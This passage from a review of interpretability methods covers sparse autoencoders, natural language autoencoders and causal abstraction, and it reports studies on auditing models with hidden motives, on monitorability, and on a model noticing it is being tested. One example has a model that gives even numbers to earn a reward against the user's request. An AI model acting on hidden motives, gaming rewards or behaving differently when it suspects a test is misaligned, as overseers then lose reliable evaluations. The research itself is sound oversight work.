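Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make the main defense of SAEs in *Position*. They accept many of these failures, but argue that SAEs are good tools for finding concepts nobody thought to look for, even if they are often poor tools for working with a concept someone has already chosen.

Most of the bad results they review are of the first kind. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested whether SAE features help detect known concepts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Across 113 tasks, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the model's original activations. This is to be expected, since an SAE can only lose information about the activation it rebuilds. In another evaluation, asking a model to mention a concept worked better than steering it with an SAE feature. After results like these, Google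 DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority.

Steering results can also depend on the random seed used to train the SAE. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports that retraining the same SAE with a different seed changed the result by more than the effect researchers would be trying to measure. It also reports that 13 of 15 SAEs gave less control over a model of astronomical images than a direction found by subtracting one average activation from another.

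Discovery is a different task because the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. In one study that Peng and colleagues describe, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines to learn what makes people click on them. They picked the features that best predicted clicks and had a language model name them. The names served as hypotheses, such as that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. More of these hypotheses held up statistically than those from other methods, and people rated them as more helpful.

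Peng and colleagues add that an unreliable feature does little harm here, because once researchers have the name, they can mark which headlines fit it and test the hypothesis directly, without using the feature again. This is a good argument for using SAEs, but it works because the name no longer has to be true of the feature. If "surprise" predicts clicks, that is a finding about headlines whether or not the feature that suggested it really responds to surprise, and it gives little evidence about the network.

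Researchers still need follow-up experiments like the Texas swap to learn about the network. Lindsey and colleagues take a similar view and compare their method to a microscope, whose value depends on the discoveries it makes possible. By that standard, finding the table for adding 6 and 9 is a success, since few people would have thought to look for it in a journal citation.

Follow-up tests can remove false entries from a list of candidate concepts, but they can't add concepts the SAE missed. The SAEs in the synthetic test missed most of the rare features, and absorption can hide part of a common one. An auditor who searches a dictionary of a million features and finds none that means "deception" therefore has only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

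## Can a model's internal state be translated into ordinary English?

An SAE gives a researcher a list of active directions, but someone still has to name each one. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which takes the activation a language model produced at one token and directly writes a few short paragraphs of English about it. These paragraphs serve as a very long concept label for one activation instead of one unit.

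*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement for general readers, describes the method as turning the thoughts of the company's model Claude into text. The technical paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), makes weaker claims about the method and describes many of its failures.

### How an NLA works

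An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study:

- The *verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe an activation. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the activation replaces the numbers that normally represent that token. The verbalizer then writes an explanation.
- The *reconstructor* receives only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. It is a copy of the original model, cut off after the layer that the activation came from, with a simple learned step that converts its final activation into a guess.

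Training begins with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets that break off at random points and, for each one, writes a summary of what a language model would need to represent to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces different outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each explanation the verbalizer writes gets a score of −‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the real activation and ĥ is the reconstructor's estimate. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps training on the new explanations. A penalty discourages large changes from the way the verbalizer wrote after the warm start.

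Researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the guesses) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's guesses give 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. The warm start alone reached an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

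Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers wrote garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The warm start and the penalty are meant to prevent this, and they seem to work. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor must rely mostly on what the words mean.

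### What the explanations helped to find

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it gave a Russian answer to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The NLA explanations referred to Russian even at tokens before "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the answer's language well before the model used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

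The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. The case is strong because they could confirm this fault without trusting the NLA, but it supports only the recurring word "Russian", not the full sentences around it.

Anthropic also tested whether NLAs help an AI agent find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to behave badly. Agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without one. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the badly behaved model, so when it mentioned the motive, it may have been drawing on what it had learned from the same training rather than on the activation. The NLA still helps an auditor, but its success here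 is weaker evidence that the text describes the activation.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested how well a small open model, Qwen3-8B, could guess when a book was written, how old a blogger was, or what a writer's native language was. It used 32 wordings of each question. For nearly every wording, the model guessed more accurately from natural language autoencoder (NLA) explanations of its own activations than from the text itself. The verbalizer, which writes these explanations, received only the activations, so the activations must have encoded relevant clues, though the verbalizer may have drawn the conclusions itself.

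There is also good evidence that NLAs can name a single prominent concept. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did arithmetic with activations, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and gave the results to NLAs for four open models. Between 80% and 87% of the explanations named the expected word (here "queen"), and almost none named the subtracted word. Even in cases where explanations of the third word's activation alone (here "woman") never named the expected word, explanations of the combination named it 77% to 82% of the time. The NLAs had been trained only on ordinary activations, so this ability carried over to a new kind of input.

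### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

NLA explanations also contain many invented details. For a prompt about a rhyming couplet, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another Claude model check the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about its input. It judged about 64% of claims about the text's theme to be right, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about finer details. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a source that did not appear in the passage.

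Claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across the explanations, and seek independent evidence before relying on a finding.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, so training somewhat rewards accuracy. But the trend was noisy, and deleting a false claim related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. A claim about the wrong Korean king can still help the reconstructor, because the right activation probably resembles those for other texts about Korean kings.

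If true claims help more, we would expect false ones to become rarer during training. In the Claude NLAs, their rate stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found something worse when they followed the same recipe for three open models. False or unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose. (The correlation was strong, but any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so it doesn't show that better reconstruction causes more invention.)

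They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their explanations either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. The explanations were still informative, because a language model that read only an explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

The check may be somewhat too strict. The warm start trains the verbalizer to predict what comes next, and a prediction can accurately describe the activation even if nothing in the text so far supports it. But this can't account for all the errors. One source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation gave three other names instead.

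### Starting from false descriptions

The verbalizer learns to write from Claude's summaries, so its text might reflect Claude's guesses more than the activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers tested this by changing the summaries. They trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model.

In one version, they ended every summary with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably copied the sentence. Reinforcement learning removed it from every explanation within the first 100 of about 780 steps. This is reassuring but not surprising, because a sentence that never changes uses some of the explanation's limited space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart.

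In another version, Claude wrote deliberately false summaries. A claim counted as plausible if a Claude model judged it true of the input text.

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

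The NLA that started from false summaries nearly caught up with the normal NLA in reconstruction, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Reinforcement learning made its claims slightly more plausible but the normal NLA's claims much less plausible.

The researchers suggest two possible reasons. The first is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few true details. Claude nearly always quoted the final word of the text correctly, even when told to make everything up. A typical explanation has three paragraphs, and the last is about the final token. In earlier work, removing that paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two made little difference. The researchers also trained an NLA with only the last paragraph of each summary, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. But this was a quick experiment with a shorter training run, and the last paragraph often contains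 false claims too, so the result doesn't prove that the true parts are what matter.

The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent similar falsehoods about similar texts, the reconstructor can learn which falsehoods go with which activations. The researchers didn't test this directly.

Changing the false claims would help decide between the two. The reconstruction should barely change if it relies on a few true details, but it should get worse if the falsehoods carry information. Dingeto (2026) ran a similar test in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, using Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, which had a normal warm start. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time, and only about 2% of these changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. Hiding all the content words did ruin it, so the general topic seems to matter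 far more than the details.

The 2% is a lower bound, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The other explanation may hold elsewhere. In small artificial models, where Dingeto knew exactly what each activation should contain, standard training produced private codes in all five runs. The reconstruction depended on particular words even though the statements they formed were false.

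The experiment with false summaries used one small model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's recipe, so its very low rates of plausible claims don't apply to Claude. The Opus 4.6 NLA makes far more true claims, although its FVE is only 0.61. This difference is a reason not to treat FVE as a measure of truth.

### Identifying a state without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) offers a general reason for these results. To reproduce an activation, the reconstructor needs a text that identifies it, but that text doesn't have to describe what the activation does.

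Šekrst and Geld give the example of an explanation that says the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part alone may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the second part would not affect the score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction. They compare this to a police lineup, where a witness can describe a suspect well enough to pick them out without knowing what the suspect did that night.

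Denamganaï proves mathematically that no reconstruction score can guarantee that the words in an explanation mean what a reader thinks they mean. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "cat" and "dog" in every explanation, and the reconstructor learned to swap them back. The reconstructions would stay the same, but a human reader would misread every mention of either animal.

The warm start and the penalty make such a complete swap unlikely. Denamganaï also found that, for Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer could use its explanations as well as the one trained with it. So private codes probably aren't the main problem in that NLA, and the question is how useful its plainly worded text is to a reader.

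To measure this, Denamganaï had a language model write a short, true account of each of about 95 conversations, along with rival accounts that changed one or two details. Other systems then ranked the accounts using different evidence. A score of 0% means a system did no better than it would with evidence from the wrong conversation, and 100% means it ranked the accounts perfectly. Systems that used the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 58% to 74% at matching an account to the right conversation. But a language model that read that NLA's explanations scored only 12% at telling true accounts from close rivals. It scored about 25% with explanations from the NLA for another model, Gemma-3-12B, and 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself.

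Denamganaï ran a harder test, on whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. An auditor can't settle this by reading the conversation, so Denamganaï reran the model without the hint to find out. A linear probe could recover this fact from the activation, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, and systems that read them recovered little of this information.

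Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B and found that longer training and changes to the NLA didn't improve the results. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. But the probe result suggests that the activations in Denamganaï's models did contain this information and that the NLA left it out.

These results support Šekrst and Geld's distinction, but they mostly concern facts about the input or the cause of an answer. Hardly anyone has tested the explanations' claims about purposes, such as "deciding to soften bad news". Even Anthropic's experiment with deleting true and false claims covered only claims about the input.

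### From rabbit to mouse

Testing a claim about what an activation does requires an experiment on the model itself, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran two. In the first, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA explanation for the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line.

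The researchers edited this explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = reconstruction from the edited text − reconstruction from the original text

Then they added a multiple of Δ to the model's real activation at the line break. When the multiple was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

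The second experiment avoids the objection that a push towards "mouse" might make the model mention mice whatever it had planned. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction. However, the behavior depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to occur in the public version of the model.

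Šekrst and Geld accept that words about rewards and plans can change both the reconstruction and the model's behavior. But they argue that the support comes from the steering, not the reconstruction score, because a false description that led to the same activation would have scored just as high. They add that the result doesn't show whether the activation encodes a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. Both points seem right. The experiments independently support some NLA claims, but they don't show that the score is a valid test of the others.

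Successful steering shows that the reconstructor can turn words into effective directions, but it is weaker evidence that the original explanation was true, because Δ depends only on the two texts and the reconstructor. A researcher could write a paragraph about a rabbit by hand, change the rabbit to a mouse, and probably get a similar direction, even if the model had never planned to write "rabbit".

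A stricter test is to replace the entire activation with the reconstruction from the edited text. This is close to an interchange intervention, except that the new value comes from an English description instead of another input. The replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, it consistently produced "mouse" with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning. That is the best evidence here for an NLA's account of a plan. A natural control would be to insert the reconstruction from the unedited text, which should leave "rabbit" in place.

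Šekrst and Geld propose making such checks routine. An auditor would edit a claim about what the activation does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the auditor would steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare its behavior with what the claim predicts. The auditor would then repeat the procedure with a handwritten explanation to see how much of the effect comes from the reconstructor alone.

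This would be hardest to apply where NLAs are most attractive. Anthropic reports that NLA explanations showed signs of Claude recognising a test in 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate also changed as expected when researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from awareness of testing. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing that a prompt looks artificial would behave the same way, and that nobody can directly check what the model believed.

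### Attempts at repair

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to reconstruction rewarding a single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two possibilities, but left and right still average to zero, just as all four do. The best single guess therefore doesn't improve, and the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

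Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise using the explanation. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the reconstructor can now use the word "horizontal" to identify the original as "right". The table compares the results.

| Model and method | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions about the text answered correctly from the explanation |
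|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard recipe | 83.7% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B, standard recipe | 77.8% | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, standard recipe | 81.3% | 77.5% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA reduces fabrication while keeping the explanations almost as informative, but most claims still fail the check. The new objective, like the old one, doesn't directly reward truth.

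Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy directly by having a language model score the explanations during training. When they used this reward throughout training, false claims became rarer, but mainly because the text became vaguer. For a passage about a Korean language program at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the reward described a "likely university setting". Adding the reward only for a final 50 steps made claims substantially more accurate with little extra vagueness.

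This reward covers only claims that the judge can check against the text or its likely continuations, so claims about the model's inner state are neither rewarded nor penalized. Šekrst and Geld suggest using the error rate on checkable claims as a lower bound on the error rate for uncheckable ones, but that estimate becomes less trustworthy once training has improved only the checkable claims.

Bazzani and Mossing also gave activations from many layers and earlier tokens to the verbalizer, which improved results on most of their evaluations. Results on every evaluation improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the reconstruction continued to improve, but the explanations became worse at revealing a book's historical period and the method behind a mathematical answer.

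Dingeto changes the model under study instead of the NLA, by training extra linear classifiers alongside the model so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations. In the artificial models, new verbalizers stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small real language model, verbalizers were correct only 44% to 46% of the time, compared with nearly zero without the extra training. An independent probe could also catch false claims about the chosen facts, even after an adversary had edited the explanations to get a high reconstruction score. As with a concept bottleneck, someone has to choose the facts in advance, so the method can't check claims about things nobody expected.

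## Can a high-level description be true of a low-level computation?

Every concept label, whether one word or several paragraphs, is far shorter than the computation it describes. One might suspect that any description short enough to read must be false somewhere, because a complete one would be as long as the network itself. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, reports that Rudin concluded in 2019 that people should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions because explanations of them "must be wrong".

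A high-level description can leave out low-level detail and still be true. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson square. Saying that it pecked because the square was crimson, rather than red, adds detail but makes the explanation worse, since it suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet square. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) borrow this example from philosophy in *Causal Abstraction*. They point out that we already have all the low-level facts about a neural network, but that these facts don't give us understanding. We lack a condition for when a short description is true of the network, and their theory tries to supply one.

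### Matching interventions

The theory treats both the network and the description as *causal models*. A causal model is a list of variables with a rule for calculating each one from the others. The network's variables are its units, and the description's variables might be concepts or steps in a calculation. Two translations connect them:

- τ turns a state of the network into a state of the description.
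- ω turns an intervention on the network, such as fixing some activations, into an intervention on the description.

Write L for the low-level network, H for the high-level description, and Lᵢ for the network under intervention i. Solve means running a model and recording all its values. H is a *causal abstraction* of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

A researcher can intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result into the description's terms, or translate the intervention into those terms and run the description instead. For the description to be true of the network, both procedures must give the same result.

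In the most common version, each variable of the description corresponds to its own group of units. The description may ignore some units, merge several into one variable, or treat different values as the same. It can omit almost everything about the network and still be exactly true, as long as the omissions never change a prediction. Assembly code, for example, describes precisely what a computer does without mentioning every piece of hardware.

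For neural networks, researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. The share of swaps that give the predicted output is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which proposed this way of testing networks, illustrates it with the addition of three numbers. Suppose a network is described as first computing S = a + b and then adding c. For the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If we set S to its source value in the base run and change nothing else, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

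But this pair of inputs can't rule out a simple alternative. Suppose the network instead computes T = b + c and then adds a, and a researcher mistakes the unit for T for the unit for S. The source value of T is 11, so the swap gives 1 + 11 = 12. The false description passes the test because a and c both differ by 3 between the two inputs.

Changing the source to (4, 5, 8) solves the problem. S is still 9, so the description still predicts 12, but T is now 13. In the layer that holds only a and T, every possible swap of units gives the wrong answer:

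| Units copied from the source run | Output |
|---|---|
| T | 1 + 13 = 14 |
| a | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| Both | 4 + 13 = 17 |

Passing the test can also mislead. In a layer that still holds a, b and c separately, copying a and b together gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, although the network hasn't added anything yet. To show that the network has added a and b, the researcher must also find that it is no longer possible to change a on its own. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a forum post, raises a related objection by giving a description that satisfies the formal definition but misdescribes the low-level computation.

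Often no single unit holds S. Suppose two units have the activations

h₁ = 0.6S + 0.8c and h₂ = 0.8S − 0.6c,

and the output is 1.4h₁ + 0.2h₂, which works out to S + c. The base activations are (4.2, 0.6) and the source activations are (11.8, 2.4). Copying only the first unit gives 16.64, and copying only the second gives 6.36. But the direction (0.6, 0.8) has an activation of exactly S. Raising it from 3 to 9 means adding 6 × (0.6, 0.8), which changes the base activations to (7.8, 5.4) and the output to 12.

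*Distributed alignment search* looks for such directions automatically, by training a rotation of the layer's activations so that as many swaps as possible give the predicted output. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) report that this worked on a task from animal psychology. A network sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, with both matching or both differing. The natural description is that it compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. This description fitted a rotated layer, though it fitted no grouping of single units. A short description can evidently fit a computation that was learned rather than programmed.

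### A description that is partly right

A high-level description may be only partly true of a language model, even on a simple task. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 (a, b and c) without mistakes. They tested several descriptions at each of its 12 layers. Up to layer 4, they could swap each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could swap only the complete sum. Between these layers, the description in which the model adds a and b first was more accurate than the two that start with another pair, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and c isn't available when it processes b. But all three descriptions were only partly accurate.

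One description specified only that the network computes a + b + c, with no intermediate steps. It passed perfectly at every layer, even the early ones before any addition, for the same reason that copying a and b together gave 12. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model because it is always right and leaves the network a black box.

They also ask whether a description that passes 70% of its swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. To address this, they use different descriptions for different inputs and the trivial model for the remaining inputs. The *strength* of the result is the share of inputs that get a nontrivial description.

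In a second task, the model evaluated logical expressions, with 64 possible inputs. No single description was perfectly accurate on more than about half of the inputs. Combining two descriptions raised this to 75% in one case and 88% in another. At a threshold of 80% accuracy, even the single descriptions covered every input. So "80% accurate everywhere" and "perfect on half the inputs" can both be fair reports on the same network. The second is more useful because it comes with a list of the inputs where the description holds. But the search chose those inputs by whether the swaps worked, so until someone finds out what they have in common, the list can't be used to predict whether the description holds for a new input.

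### When the translation does the work

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the translation τ may be, so a false description can satisfy the definition if τ is chosen cleverly enough. For example, the layer in which the network forms T = b + c might also contain a copy of b, multiplied by 0.001, that later layers ignore. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the layer's activations are 1, 5 and 0.002.

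A translation can magnify the trace to recover b = 2, add b to a to get "S = 3", and subtract b from T to get "c = 3". To set S to 9, the translation works backwards and changes the activation for a to 9 − 2 = 7. The network then computes 7 + 5 = 12, as the false description predicts. The network never added a and b, so the translation must have done the addition. A pure rotation can't do this because it can't magnify the trace.

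Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is very general. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts and digital images do.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
3. In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the description.
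5. The network performs the task correctly.

If these hold and the translation can be as complex as we like, then *any* algorithm for the task passes every interchange intervention on *any* such network. Roughly, the translation can work like a lookup table that identifies the input from the activation, works out what the algorithm would output after the swap, and supplies an activation that makes the network produce that output.

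Their experiments go further than the theorem, because descriptions also scored highly on some networks that couldn't do the task. Those scores can't reflect how the networks solve it. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi are at a bar and that Kristi gives something to someone, and has to continue with "Juana". The description's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear translation, this description reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. On the task with two pairs of objects, accuracy exceeded 80% on a random network.

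The simplest remedy is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. This helped a great deal. For the largest language model tested, accuracy under linear translations rose roughly as the model's own performance improved during training, while a complex translation scored almost perfectly from the start of training. But the linear scores sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may supply part of the solution to the task.

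The restriction to rotations also assumes that networks store information along directions. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. However, small recurrent networks can store a sequence of symbols by encoding each symbol in an activation's direction and the symbol's position in the activation's size. Sutter and colleagues also cite work suggesting that some concepts have non-linear representations. So although the restriction makes a pass more convincing, it makes a failure less convincing, because the network may use the concept in a form that no rotation can isolate.

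Sutter and colleagues think *generalisation* may offer a better remedy. Their theorem shows that a suitable translation exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples and apply it to new ones. When they trained the non-linear translation on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names rather than a general way to find the variable. This test is easy to run, and a true description should pass it. But passing doesn't prove that a description is true, since in the main experiments the translations worked on new sentences with familiar names, even for random networks.

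The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, made a similar argument. They argued that if any mapping between physical states and computational states is allowed, almost any object runs almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that whether a system implements an algorithm depends on which mappings we allow, and suggest choosing them with generalisation and prediction in mind. On this view, the claim "this network computes a + b first" is incomplete until someone specifies the permitted mappings.

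### Several descriptions of one network

Even with strict rules, more than one description can pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check the possibilities exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched it in two ways:

- They looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that compute XOR without the rest, and then for logical steps that matched the neurons in each circuit. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each.
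- They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

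These counts make the problem look worse than it is. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But if one layer calculates a value and the next passes it on, a researcher can correctly find the value in both. XOR also has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), which leaves few swaps to try. Fewer explanations survived as the researchers made the task harder by training a network on more logic gates at once, up to four.

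Two different algorithms that both pass the test are harder to excuse. The problem may also affect larger networks. In a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't resolve the problem in the XOR experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a different explanation.

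One reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation predicts and controls the network well enough. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a version of this view in which researchers can use SAE features as tools without claiming that they are the model's real concepts. This is reasonable when the rival explanations give the same answer for everything we want to predict. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that explanations that fit the same data equally well can make different predictions about new data. "S = a + b" and "T = b + c" both predicted 12 for the source (4, 5, 6), and someone who tested only that source would have made wrong predictions for most other inputs.

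The choice of analysis can matter as much as the choice of inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible methodological choices and found that evidence about circuits did not hold across them. The paper focuses on explanations filed with regulators, who would normally see the result of only one analysis.

### Frictionless planes

Most labels for units in real networks fail some of their tests, so they are at best approximately true. Philosophers have defended such descriptions as *idealisations*, deliberate distortions that make a subject easier to understand. Sullivan notes that scientific theories have never had to be strictly true, and that idealisations are common in them. In *Idealization and Explainable AI*, Fleisher argues that a simplified model of a black-box system can help people understand the system's decisions in the same way, "when things go well".

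No surface is frictionless, but the idealisation of a frictionless surface is still safe to use because we can measure the friction coefficient and tell when to stop using it. A block on a frictionless plane tilted at 30 degrees accelerates at 4.9 metres per second squared. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.02, it accelerates at about 4.7, so the idealisation is off by less than 4%. On a rough surface with a coefficient of 0.6, a block at rest doesn't move at all.

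Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give an example of a computational description with similarly clear limits. It describes the addition of two whole numbers as rounding each down to a multiple of ten and then adding the results. For 17 + 25, it gives 10 + 20 = 30, while the real sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The description is ten too low whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, so anyone who knows this can tell from the two numbers whether to trust it. This is true of 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5.

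The main objection to defending concept labels as idealisations is that an idealisation helps only if its users know where it fails. A physicist who ignores friction can use the friction coefficient to judge when that is reasonable, but concept labels rarely come with anything comparable. Average accuracy is not a substitute, because the errors may all occur on the inputs that matter most. Someone who reads the label "snow" beside a unit and doesn't know that white beaches also activate it is misinformed, even if a physicist would accept an error of the same size.

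Still, revising a description until it fits every result may make it explain less. Suppose a network compares pairs of objects correctly except for one pair, which it wrongly treats as a match. A description with that exception built in would pass every test. But Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that we could then no longer call the exception a mistake, because the network would be matching the description exactly. A simpler description without the exception is less accurate, but we can use it to identify what went wrong.

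The same choice arises for a unit that is active on snow and on some white beaches. It could be a snow detector that makes mistakes, or an accurate detector of pale ground. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest checking whether the larger system tends to correct the unusual response. For example, if further training on beach photographs made the unit stop responding to sand, that would be some reason to call its earlier responses to sand mistakes.

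## What if a network's concepts have no human name?

Ordinary language may have no phrase for what a unit detects, though people assume it does when they call the unit a faulty snow detector or an accurate detector of pale ground. Suppose a unit is active on sunlit snow, white sand and the foam of breaking waves, but not on snow in shadow or on white walls. Someone who looks through the images that activate it most will probably label it "snow", because most of them show snow and no other word comes closer.

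Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines categorize the world differently, even where they seem to agree. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, a unit that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. They accept the label "sentiment" but would add a small M, for "machine", as a reminder that the unit's category probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out.

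### Does a hard task require human concepts?

Freiesleben divides the usual case for human concepts in networks into four steps:

1. Networks can do tasks that once only people could do, such as classifying videos.
2. People rely on concepts to do these tasks.
3. Networks must therefore have developed the same concepts.
4. They store these concepts in identifiable parts, such as single units.

He finds strong practical evidence for step 1. However, theory doesn't yet explain why networks work so well, and some succeed through shortcuts, such as recognising wolves by the snow behind them. He doesn't assess step 2. He considers the evidence for step 3 mixed and the evidence for single units weak, partly because of his objections to Network Dissection.

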